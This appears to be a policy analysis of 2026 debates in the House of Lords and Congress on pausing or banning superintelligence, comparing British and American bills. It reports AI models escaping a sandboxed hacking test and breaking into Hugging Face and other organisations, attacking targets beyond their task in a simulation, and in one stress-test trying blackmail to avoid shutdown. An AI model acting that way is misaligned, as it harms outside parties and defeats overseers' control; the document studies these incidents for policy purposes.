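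| Lord Strasburger (Liberal Democrat) | A self-improving system that removes humans, or lasting repression by whoever controls it | Binding international regulation | For; "our only hope" |
| Lord Tarassenko (crossbench) | The next, more general generation of models | An ethics commission; legal powers for AISI to test models | Against; unenforceable |
| Bishop of Hereford | Intelligence that sets its own goals without wisdom or love | A halt until machines have such virtues and people can safely shut them down | For |
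| Lord Stevenson of Balmacara (Labour) | Regulators unable to cope | New regulatory arrangements that build on AISI | Against suppressing development |
| Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee (non-affiliated) | Systems that outsmart experts and endanger national security | Official recognition of the extinction risk; international efforts at prohibition | For, with commitments that others can verify |
| Lord Patel (crossbench) | AI that thinks for itself and develops weapons people cannot control | National rules and cooperation with countries that already regulate | Against; it would not work |
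| Lord Clement-Jones (Liberal Democrat) | No method of controlling systems cleverer than people | Binding rules on development; international red lines | For, until scientists agree how to proceed safely |
| Lord Markham (Conservative) | North Korea or a terrorist group getting there first | Heavy investment in testing; a kill switch that Britain would share with the world | Against a one-sided moratorium |

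On this reading, five speakers were in favour and four against, with Neville-Jones in between. The count is weak evidence of opinion in the House as a whole, because peers choose which debates to speak in. Party only partly predicted speakers' positions. The two Labour speakers disagreed, while both Liberal Democrats were in favour and neither Conservative thought a moratorium workable.

A few of the entries are debatable. Patel said early in his speech that he agreed with another peer about moratoriums, but later said they would not work. Markham objected to Britain or the West stopping alone, which Hunt had not proposed. Stevenson asked the minister to confirm that the government would not suppress superintelligence, but did not discuss a temporary halt.

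Even the four opponents wanted the government to do more. Tarassenko's proposal to make companies open their models to AISI would have changed the law more than anything ministers had offered.

Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered for the government. She described the work of AISI and existing regulators, said international collaboration was essential and listed the forums in which Britain took part. The question was about a moratorium, but she did not use the word. She came closest to answering at the end, when she said that being a global leader in developing and using AI was "the way that will keep us safest of all".

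### The case for a moratorium

Supporters relied heavily on statements by AI developers. Hunt quoted an essay published that week by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who doubted that society was mature enough for the power AI was about to give it. Hunt and Foster also cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said in Davos the week before that he would support a pause if all other companies and countries joined.

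A sceptic could answer that company heads like to make their products sound powerful, and that Hassabis gives up nothing by making a promise with such a condition. But the condition is also a good argument for a treaty. If each company keeps going because it expects the others to, none can safely stop first, and only governments could make them all stop together.

The argument most relevant to British policy came from Clement-Jones, who said that nobody knows how to contain a system cleverer than people in every field, so it would be too late to regulate how people used it. If he is right, rules for hospitals and banks would not help, because the harm could begin in the developer's data centre before any of them had bought the product.

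The evidence peers offered for this was mixed. Several mentioned an experiment in which an AI model tried blackmail to avoid being shut down. According to the Library's briefing, researchers were stress-testing models in a fictional company. The result shows that a model can choose a harmful act to protect itself, but not how often one would do so in ordinary use. The Bishop of Hereford wrongly described such models as early examples of "super AI".

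Strasburger said that in a 2022 survey most AI researchers had given at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey, by the research group AI Impacts, found a median answer of 10% when the question mentioned human inability to control AI and 5% when it did not. Only about 17% of those invited took part. Strasburger compared the risk with aviation, where even a 1% risk would be unthinkable. Both survey figures exceed 1%, but the comparison also assumes that the researchers' estimates are meaningful. Aviation engineers can check their estimates against crash records, while AI researchers have no comparable data.

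Hunt's first precedent was embryo research, an example he took from Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry into human fertilisation and embryology. Her committee proposed banning experiments on human embryos more than 14 days old. At the time, scientists could keep an embryo alive for only about two days. The limit has lasted for 40 years. Hunt thought it had helped British science because researchers knew what was allowed and the public trusted the rules.

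This is a strong reply to anyone who says it is too early to regulate something that does not exist, but it gives less guidance on what the rule should be. An inspector can count 14 days, but no speaker proposed a limit on AI development that would be as simple to check. Harding had asked for a commission of ethicists, philosophers and social scientists, not a moratorium. In June she told peers that banning the technology would be "a really bad idea".

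Hunt's other precedents were a nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which over 98% of countries have ratified. Clement-Jones added the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer. He said every country had signed it within two years, but the last United Nations members did not ratify it until 2009. The treaty still shows that rivals can agree on a shared danger. However, manufacturers could switch to other chemicals, and it is less obvious what an AI company would accept in place of superintelligence.

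### The case against

Opponents could point to the lack of an agreed definition. On 26 January, in reply to an earlier question from Hunt, Lloyd said that people were still debating what superintelligence was and whether anyone could achieve it, according to Hansard. On 8 January, Viscount Camrose, the former AI minister, had called for an internationally accepted definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks. He said that without one, regulation would always lag behind the technology.

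Tarassenko supplied a definition from a Google DeepMind paper, which ranks AI on five levels. A system at the fifth level outperforms all humans. Narrow systems, built for one kind of task, are ranked separately from general ones. AlphaFold had already reached the fifth level for narrow AI, while general AI was still at the first. A ban on "superhuman AI" that covered both kinds would therefore outlaw AlphaFold, a tool for medical research. Legislators could avoid that by banning only general systems, though a regulator would still struggle to judge a model in training.

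Peers also disagreed about timing. When Baroness Berger asked on 3 February when superintelligence would arrive, Leong replied that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Lord Ranger of Northwood, a Conservative, responded that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, if at all (Hansard, 2026).

Checking that everyone has stopped is a harder problem. Markham pointed out that North Korea built nuclear weapons even though enriching uranium requires large, visible facilities. He thought superintelligence would need far fewer resources and be much easier to hide. He probably underestimated the resources, since training a leading model still takes a data centre large enough for inspectors to find. Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park had told peers on 8 January that the necessary chips depend on a scarce supply of specialised machines. Markham's objection will become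 stronger if training comes to need far fewer resources.

Even good inspections would need the agreement of the main AI powers. Neville-Jones, who shared Hunt's fears, expected Trump to refuse to regulate at home and to obstruct other countries' efforts. Markham feared that a rival would carry on while restrictions held the West back. He said superintelligence was probably "a winner-takes-all world", in which whoever reached it first would dominate the rest.

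That conclusion assumes that the winner could control what it had built. Hunt assumed the opposite when he argued that no country, including the United States and China, had an interest in losing control of its own armed forces and infrastructure. Stopping is dangerous for a country if a rival could build superintelligence and control it, but if nobody could control it, every government has a reason to call off the race. Markham proposed investigating whether a kill switch was possible, and a working one would remove much of the disagreement.

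Patel was most concerned about the benefits that would be lost under a moratorium. He said scientists now know the shapes of the body's proteins and need AI to work out how those proteins cause or prevent disease. He also hoped for advances in energy and climate management. If a moratorium exempted specialised systems such as AlphaFold, the loss would depend on how much medical research came to need general models.

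Stevenson raised a more immediate objection to taking on superintelligence, saying that Ofcom already had enough to do and had not yet met Parliament's expectations for the Online Safety Act. Other members gave priority to different subjects. In a July debate on AI's effects on society, reproduced by Westminster Brief, an MP proposed extending the digital services tax to AI companies so that tax rules would not make machines artificially cheaper than workers.

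Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative peer and Spectator columnist, found the discussion absurd. In the magazine's *Can superintelligent AI be regulated?* (2026), he compared the peers who had questioned Lloyd on 26 January to Caligula, the Roman emperor who declared war on the god of the sea. The comparison is fair if no government can influence AI development. Britain alone probably cannot stop it, but Hunt was asking ministers to negotiate with governments that might be able to.

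### What ministers said, and what Labour had promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The Library's briefing traces what followed. In January 2025 the government said it would make AISI a statutory body and consult on legislation. In March a minister said the consultation would come "in due course". The Guardian reported in June that ministers had put off a short bill in favour of a more comprehensive one in the next session. But on 3 December the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs that she was considering "specific areas where we may need to act" rather than a big, all-encompassing bill.

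By then, ministers in the Lords routinely replied that the government did not speculate on future legislation and could not confirm when a bill would appear. One told peers this on 17 November, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). Ministers did not deny the risk, and Lloyd wrote in an answer of 17 December, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously".

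The following exchanges show how the answers developed in the Lords.

| Date in 2026 | What a member asked | The minister's answer on legislation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Whether regulating users gives developers a free pass | The government was still working out what to regulate |
| 22 January | When it would legislate on superintelligence | Existing regulators would apply common principles |
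| 26 January | Why it had not published even a consultation | It would keep peers informed about any consultation |
| 29 January | Whether it would propose an international moratorium | It was prepared to take further action but could not speculate |
| 3 February | When it would regulate powerful AI | It would legislate "where necessary" |
| 4 June | Why it had changed its approach | Existing regulators understood their own sectors |
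| 16 July | When AI regulation would arrive | It would legislate where it saw a need |

Some replies had little to do with the question. On 22 January Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, asked what mechanisms the government was setting up to keep increasingly autonomous systems under human control. Leong named none in his reply. According to Hansard (2026), he said that every great advance had its doubters, mentioned the moon landing and Henry Ford, and described £500 million of investment in British AI.

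Ministers relied most on AISI, and sometimes overstated its work. In the same exchange Leong said the government was making sure that AISI did "all the necessary tests" before companies released their products. Tarassenko pointed out a week later that AISI tests models only under voluntary agreements with their developers. On 3 February Leong said AISI had conducted more than 30 tests "in the last couple of months". But Narayan had already said in December that it had tested over 30 models, and Lloyd gave the same total in June for the institute's two and a half years of work.

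AISI can find that a model is dangerous and tell the company and the security services, but it cannot compel the company to act, so the final decision remains with the company. Lloyd said that Anthropic, OpenAI and others had strengthened their safeguards as a result of AISI's findings, which is a real achievement given this limit.

The government's main argument was that AI is a general-purpose technology, so the law should apply at the point of use. A medicines regulator, for example, knows more about medical AI than a new AI regulator would. This is reasonable for a faulty diagnostic tool, but it does not explain what had happened to the manifesto promise, which concerned a few companies and the models they develop. Peers had heard in 2023 that very few existing regulators could examine developers.

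Leong's doubt about a single bill also did not apply to what Labour had promised, which was much narrower than a law covering every use of AI. Such a broad law would indeed be hard to write.

### The June debate on a cross-sector bill

The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include an AI bill, but it announced a regulating for growth bill, which would let companies try out new products, including AI, under specially adjusted rules. On 4 June Lord Holmes of Richmond, whose own AI bill had fallen in 2024, opened a debate on whether Britain needed one law for AI across all sectors.

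His first examples were current harms. He said in the debate (Hansard, 2026) that AI was rejecting young job applicants who did not know it had assessed them. He wanted a law based on principles such as transparency and accountability, with a responsible officer for AI in businesses. Such a law would help job applicants but would not necessarily stop a company from training a dangerous model. Other speakers also asked for rules on AI development. Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, a Labour peer, asked whether ministers would require tests of high-risk AI before release.

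The case for urgency had become more concrete since January because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour supporter of ControlAI's campaign, said that a company more interested in profit might have released it to everyone. Lord Young countered that Anthropic had given the model to AISI for testing without any law requiring it, which he took as proof that companies have commercial reasons to be careful. That decision is good evidence about Anthropic, but it does not address Watson's worry about the least careful developer.

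Young feared that more paperwork would favour large companies with compliance departments over small competitors. He opposed a single regulator and suggested that Britain work out transnational rules with the United States, based on American principles of free speech.

Two other Conservatives also opposed a single regulator but wanted changes. Lord Harper proposed a short law that would require existing regulators to apply a common set of AI principles. Markham thought no single body could deal with AI in defence, health, education and the media, and wanted each regulator to be responsible for AI in its own field. Baroness Antrobus, a Labour peer, said AI in warfare needed separate treatment.

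Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a crossbencher and former Lord Chief Justice, preferred a single regulator. He said that lawyers who use AI face the same questions as other professions about confidentiality, bias, copyright and training. He therefore wanted one set of principles, adjusted for each sector where necessary. Harper also wanted common principles, so the two disagreed mainly about who should enforce them.

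None of these plans deals fully with loss of control. Existing regulators lack authority over development, and a single regulator would need staff who could examine frontier models. Tarassenko came closer with a private member's bill he had drafted to make AISI an independent statutory body, but it was not drawn in the ballot that decides which bills get time. He said that, as things stand, a future government that shared Trump's view of AI could close the institute overnight. Independence would make that harder, but AISI would also need the power to insist on seeing a model, which he had requested in January.

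Lord Rees of Ludlow, a crossbencher and former president of the Royal Society, was less concerned about a takeover by superintelligence. He feared that sabotage or failure of connected networks, such as electricity grids and the internet, could set off a global breakdown. He said regulators would find this harder to prevent than the spread of atom bombs, because a cybercriminal does not need a conspicuous factory.

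Watson asked Lloyd to explain why the government had dropped its commitment to binding rules on developers. Lloyd had almost finished her reply without giving a reason when Harper pointed out that seven minutes remained and asked for one. Lloyd repeated that AI had many applications and that regulators understood the risks in their own sectors, which had been just as true when Labour made the promise in 2024.

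By 16 July Britain had a new prime minister, and a viscount asked whether he knew of and supported the policy of relying on existing regulators. In the exchange, which Westminster Brief reproduces, the minister talked about regulators' funding and expertise but did not mention the prime minister. Holmes's question of whether an AI bill would give everyone more clarity came up again at the end. The minister said the government would look for gaps in the law and act "if we need to".

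## Summer 2026: AI agents break into outside systems and two bills propose a ban

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. The same day, a minister told the House of Lords that the government would act on AI "if we need to". On 20 July, OpenAI found that the intruders were probably its own AI agents, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins. By late September, legislators in London and Washington had introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont sponsored the American bill, and his office cited the incidents as a reason for it.

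### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in an environment isolated from the internet. The agents broke out and compromised Hugging Face, and OpenAI later acknowledged that they had also accessed four other public services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) concluded that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

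On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. The models had reached the internet from third parties' test environments. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that harmful software from one of them, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic said the evaluations had been set up wrongly. Meta gave a similar explanation after one of its models hacked another company, saying a configuration error had given the model access to the internet.

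AISI later saw related behaviour in a simulation. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that an early version of OpenAI's newest model attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test ran without OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks, so the results do not show how often the public version would do this.

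### Loss of control in miniature, or badly configured tests

The sponsors of both bills treat such events as early cases of AI escaping control. Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill with Sanders. In a clip transcribed in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, he said companies kept admitting that their models had "escaped human control or defied human orders". Sobel, the Labour MP behind the British bill, wrote of "an early warning shot" and added that there might not be many more.

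The explanations from Anthropic and Meta support a less alarming interpretation. A hacking test rewards an agent for breaking into systems. If someone accidentally connects the test to the internet, the agent may treat a real company as part of the exercise. The obvious remedy is to set up tests more carefully.

That reading fits Meta's case well but OpenAI's less well. OpenAI's agents got out of an environment that was supposed to contain them, and hundreds then worked together on an attack that did not help with the task as OpenAI had set it. AISI's result also counts against blaming everything on a stray internet connection, because the model went beyond its task in a simulation that had no connection to the real targets. The two readings are partly compatible, since better isolation would have prevented some of the damage without changing what the agents would do when they had the chance.

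None of this shows loss of control in the sense of a situation that people cannot readily reverse. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had identified them, although it identified them a week after the attack ended, too late to stop it. The UN's scientific panel did not conclude that humans had lost control either.

Sanders's office said that companies had promised to pause if their technology became too hard to operate safely, and that none had taken "meaningful steps" to do so. This was too sweeping, since *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. A sceptic can reply that OpenAI chose when to stop and restart, which is a large part of what the two bills would change.

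### Sobel's bill: AI that can overcome the state

ControlAI wrote the British bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel introduced it on 8 September as a private member's bill.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Because the definition depends on this threat rather than on how intelligent a system is, it might cover a system that was good only at disabling military networks and could exclude one that outperformed every scientist in Britain. The list of authorities omits Parliament and the courts, even though the bill is meant to keep humans in charge.

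A ban on such a system would be of little use if the authorities found out about it only after it had overcome them. Most of the bill therefore deals with what it calls precursors:

- *Precursor resources* are the inputs needed to build superintelligence. The home secretary would have to include computing power. Designated suppliers, such as the operator of a large data centre, would record who used their computers, how much they used and, as far as the supplier knew, for what purpose.
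- *Precursor skills* are abilities that suggest a system is getting close. The draft names four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system has to be able to do these things with little meaningful human direction.
- *Precursor accelerants* are goals that would make superintelligence much easier to reach. The draft names one, AI that largely carries out AI research by itself, and makes pursuing it a crime.

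AI companies already use agents to write and test code. Whether that would break the law on accelerants depends on how much the agents decide for themselves. An engineer who approves the aims and methods before each main stage would probably comply, but one who tells an agent to find a better training method and comes back a week later might not.

Anyone who intentionally develops superintelligence, or is reckless about the risk of doing so, could go to prison for life. This main offence is also wider than the definition suggests, because the draft counts work designed to improve one of the four skills as helping to develop superintelligence. A British security firm might therefore commit the offence by training an agent to break into systems without human help, even if it did so to let clients find and fix their weaknesses. Good intentions or compliance with a voluntary code would not be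 a defence.

The bill would also give the government powers that AISI lacks. Inspectors could enter a company's premises, test its models, and stop the company from recording their methods. If a model's precursor skills came close to threatening national security, the home secretary could order the developer to stop for up to six months, even if the developer had broken no law. The home secretary could renew the order after explaining why to Parliament.

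The draft bill's clause on fines for ignoring the required safety precautions refers to the wrong subsection, one about how often ministers must review their evidence. A committee of MPs could easily correct this, but only if the bill reached that stage.

### Two dates and two definitions for the American bill

Sanders and Casar filed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 and 24 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House of Representatives. MeriTalk and the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) say it was introduced on 3 September, the day Sanders announced it, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) still described the proposal as unnumbered when the two men unveiled the legislation on 23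 September.

The definition changed between the announcement and the filing. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The September 23 press release, published in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that exceeds human performance across "most" domains. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, whatever its general intelligence.

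The change in definition matters for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the announcement. Axios reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as AGI, or human-level AI. If he was right, the first definition might have outlawed a model that customers were about to use. Under the second, OpenAI could argue that the model matches people but does not exceed them.

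Besides the ban, the bill would immediately pause work on advanced AI, which it defines as systems trained with 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) or more operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice as many, so the pause would cover far more than the latest models.

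The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who disliked the department could therefore prolong the pause by leaving its posts empty, as could a Congress that refused to fund it. After the pause, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

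| | Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (Britain) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security by overcoming the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
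| Trigger for earlier action | Work on four listed skills; automated AI research; use of large amounts of computing power, which suppliers must record | Training with 10^25 or more operations; "precursor characteristics" such as the ability to deceive people or modify its own functions |
| Regulator | The home secretary, who may delegate enforcement to a public body | A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with an advisory board of experts |
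| Highest penalties | Life in prison; for companies, a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater; forfeiture of models and equipment | 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company |
| International clause | The home secretary must seek a worldwide ban and help to convene ministers from other countries at least twice a year | The new department must work with the State Department to seek agreements on a ban; export controls |

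The American sponsors call dissolving a company the "corporate death penalty". They compare the prison term to existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

### Three systems under both bills

Suppose a company trains a language model with 5 × 10^25 operations, tests it thoroughly and finds no dangerous ability. The American bill would stop the project during the pause because the model used five times the threshold amount of computation. The test results would help only later, when the company applied for approval. The British draft would not class the model as superintelligence, so the company could continue. It would have to take whatever precautions the home secretary had set, in proportion to the risk, and its data centre might have to record the training run. British prosecutors could still consider a case if the tests had missed something, because the draft presumes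 a substantial risk where someone's work has materially improved one of the four skills.

Suppose a second company trains a smaller model, with 10^24 operations, and finds that it interferes with attempts to shut it down. The American pause would not apply. It is less clear whether the rest of the bill would, because the sponsors have described this part in different ways. On 3 September Sanders's office included systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" in the ban, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. But under the summary issued that day and the later press release, the new agency would supervise the removal of such abilities, which suggests that a developer could repair the model and keep it. Casar says the bill bans systems with precursor characteristics, whereas Stan describes one of these, a system's ability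 to modify its own functions, as a warning sign. The model would probably fall under the new agency's authority, but its developer would not necessarily be breaking the law.

Sobel's bill might not cover this model. Its definition concerns subverting human authority, but it counts only state authorities, not a company's engineers. Resistance to shutdown is also not one of the four precursor skills, though the home secretary could add it by regulation with Parliament's approval. As drafted, the bill would let ministers act if the model avoided shutdown by breaking into another computer or manipulating a member of staff into serious harm, but perhaps not if it merely ignored the command.

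The third system is an app that puts one person's face on another's body. Neither bill would cover it, because the app needs little computing power and cannot overthrow anyone, and a person decides whose face to use. Victims would have to rely on the laws that Britain and the United States have already passed against making or publishing sexual deepfakes. But if an AI agent cloned voices, chose its own victims and persuaded them to hand over their savings, it would show two of the British bill's four precursor skills, manipulation and the acquisition of money. A law about superintelligence could then be used against a system that had only committed fraud.

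It is harder to say whether the British bill would cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face. They clearly had the first of its precursor skills, since they gained unauthorised access to computers without anyone directing them to. But the bill applies only to activities of which a substantial part takes place in Britain, so it is more likely to affect Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, than OpenAI. The American bill would cover OpenAI's work in the United States, and its pause would have applied to the models if, as seems very likely, they took more than 10^25 operations to train.

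### Objections and the sponsors' replies

British ministers had complained in January that people disagreed about what superintelligence was. Both bills narrow that disagreement to more specific questions. The American press release refers to human performance but does not specify whether this means an average adult or the best specialist in each field. A system might outperform most people at chemistry, law and programming and still do worse than a good specialist in each. There is also no obvious way to count domains.

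Casar describes the idea more simply, as AI that "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off", but nobody can safely confirm that a system fits this description by building it and trying to control it. The precursors in both bills are more practical, because a regulator can test whether a model deceives people or breaks into computers. They are still partly vague, and the British draft leaves much of the detail to regulations, in which the home secretary could set test methods and thresholds, and to experts, who would judge whether an improvement in a skill was "meaningful".

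Computing power, by contrast, is easy to measure but is a weak indicator of danger. A system trained on weather records could exceed 10^25 operations and be harmless, while a small model specialised in hacking could fall well below that threshold. The threshold would also become less useful as training methods improved. If the computation needed halved each year, a model that takes 5 × 10^25 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^25 within three years.

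Casar responds to worries about the bill's breadth by saying it would not pause all AI, and he has expressed excitement about medical breakthroughs. He also stresses the parts of the bill that depend on what a system can do. On a press call reported in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he called its restrictions on recursive self-improvement critical and pointed to its ban on using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons. These provisions could cover a small but dangerous model, though the developer of a large, harmless model would still have to wait.

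On the day of the announcement, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would deprive Americans of medical discoveries, higher productivity and lower prices. This objection is stronger the longer the pause lasts, and the bill sets no end date. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors and wants Congress to confront superintelligence, but he did not endorse the ban and prefers "a more measured approach".

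The objection about rivals abroad has the most political force. The day before the bill's release, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever won superintelligence would win overall, and that the United States was well ahead of China. He also announced that his government's documents would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Officials would then be using that name to promote something much broader than what Sanders and Casar want to ban.

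Sanders answers that President Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and that Trump could do the same with China's Xi Jinping, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The comparison supports negotiating, but it does not really support the bill's timing. The bill would pause American development at once and seek agreements alongside the pause, whereas Reagan did not scrap American missiles before asking Gorbachev to follow. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the industry, oppose a compulsory pause without an international agreement. He argues for domestic rules on the grounds that no other industry gets to regulate itself according to how much risk it is willing to take.

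The sponsors would do better to use Lord Hunt's argument from January that no country has an interest in losing control of its own armed forces and infrastructure. But that argument supports only a ban on superintelligence itself. A pause on every model above 10^25 operations would also cover ordinary commercial products, and Chinese companies would be free to sell theirs during the pause.

The British bill has a different problem with rivals, because most frontier models come from American and Chinese companies and a British ban would prevent little on its own. Its supporters present it as a first step towards a treaty. The bill would require the home secretary to report to Parliament each year on the negotiations, and to prepare and rehearse plans for a superintelligence built in another country. Those duties might be more useful than the criminal offences, since Britain has far more influence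 over its own preparations than over AI development abroad.

### Support and prospects

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the American bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. Their support shows that some people who work on AI are alarmed about it, but the views of a few employees who chose to speak publicly don't show what most of their colleagues think.

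The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Its sponsors seemed to be planning for the next Congress, telling reporters that the bill should be a top priority for Democrats if the party won back both chambers in November. When accused of alarmism, Sanders said he would rather hear that than be "asleep at the wheel".

On the day Sobel introduced his bill, the British government said it would not support a ban but was "exploring" narrower action on risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). The letter from more than 70 MPs and peers reached Burnham three days later, so they were in effect asking him to reverse that decision, which he did not do.

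The signatories were influential but few, at about one in 20 members of the two Houses. Supporters of a private member's bill need at least 100 MPs to cut off an opponent's long speech and force a vote in the Commons. Sobel would have fallen short of that number even if every signatory had been an MP.

Sobel's bill was due for second reading, the first debate on its general principles, on Friday 13 November. On such Fridays MPs work through a list of bills, and once time runs out a single MP can block any remaining bill by calling out "object". It is unclear whether MPs reached Sobel's. He had said the proposal would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". That is a more modest aim than changing the law, and a bill can achieve it without passing.

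## The US Congress from risk-evaluation bills to the 2026 midterm elections

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to make the government test AI for loss of control, a year before Sanders and Casar proposed to ban superintelligence. House members produced a longer bill on catastrophic risk in 2026, and much of the debate was about which state laws it should override. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law when Democrats won both chambers that November.

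### A federal test for loss of control

The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, would have to take part. They would have to hand over a system's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) if the department asked. A company that refused could not release its system and would owe at least $1 million a day.

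Officials would collect data on how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill lists loss of control first among these incidents, followed by others that include the risk of a hostile country or terrorist group using the system as a weapon, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious harm to civil liberties, competition and the labour market. It also covers "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do.

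The bill describes seven kinds of "loss-of-control scenario", and any one of them meets the definition. Subverting a shutdown mechanism counts, and so does behaving contrary to instructions, even if nobody is harmed. An agent that deleted a file against an engineer's instructions would qualify, even if the engineer could restore the file a minute later. Such a broad definition would give testers plenty of cases to study, but Congress could not infer from a high count of small failures how likely people were to lose control permanently.

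The bill also sets no pass mark, so a company that cooperated with the tests could release its system whatever the results. The department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on standards and licensing. It would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence if that seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

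In 2023 the two senators wanted an independent body to license developers. Their 2025 bill would gather evidence first, which might win over doubtful colleagues but would meanwhile let companies release systems that did badly. The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee, and AGORA, a database of AI legislation, still listed it as a proposal in February 2026.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a much broader draft called the Great American AI Act. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that they argued in an accompanying article that AI policy would last only if both parties wrote it. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would agree to override state AI laws. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something*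 (2026), Trahan said she came to support a bill because of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model with unusual hacking abilities.

The draft was 269 pages long and also covered school lessons, research computing and labour statistics. It would have given $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the American AI Safety Institute. The centre would have overseen companies' safety reports and licensed outside auditors to check the companies' work.

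Bullock, who researches serious risks from advanced AI, considered the draft the best federal plan for frontier AI so far but opposed it because it would override too many state laws. He also found that a company would have to hire an auditor but might not have to act on the auditor's advice. The draft would have protected employees from retaliation if they reported a breach of federal law, but not if they reported a serious danger that broke no law. This gap matters for loss of control because few laws forbid a company from building a system it may be unable to stop.

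Industry, civil society and labour groups objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft fell short of what the problem required, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill, so the sponsors split it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. The House Science Committee approved its share in July, though *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) gives conflicting accounts of whether this was all 11. None had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped to recombine the bills for a vote in December.

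### What the FRONTIER Act would require

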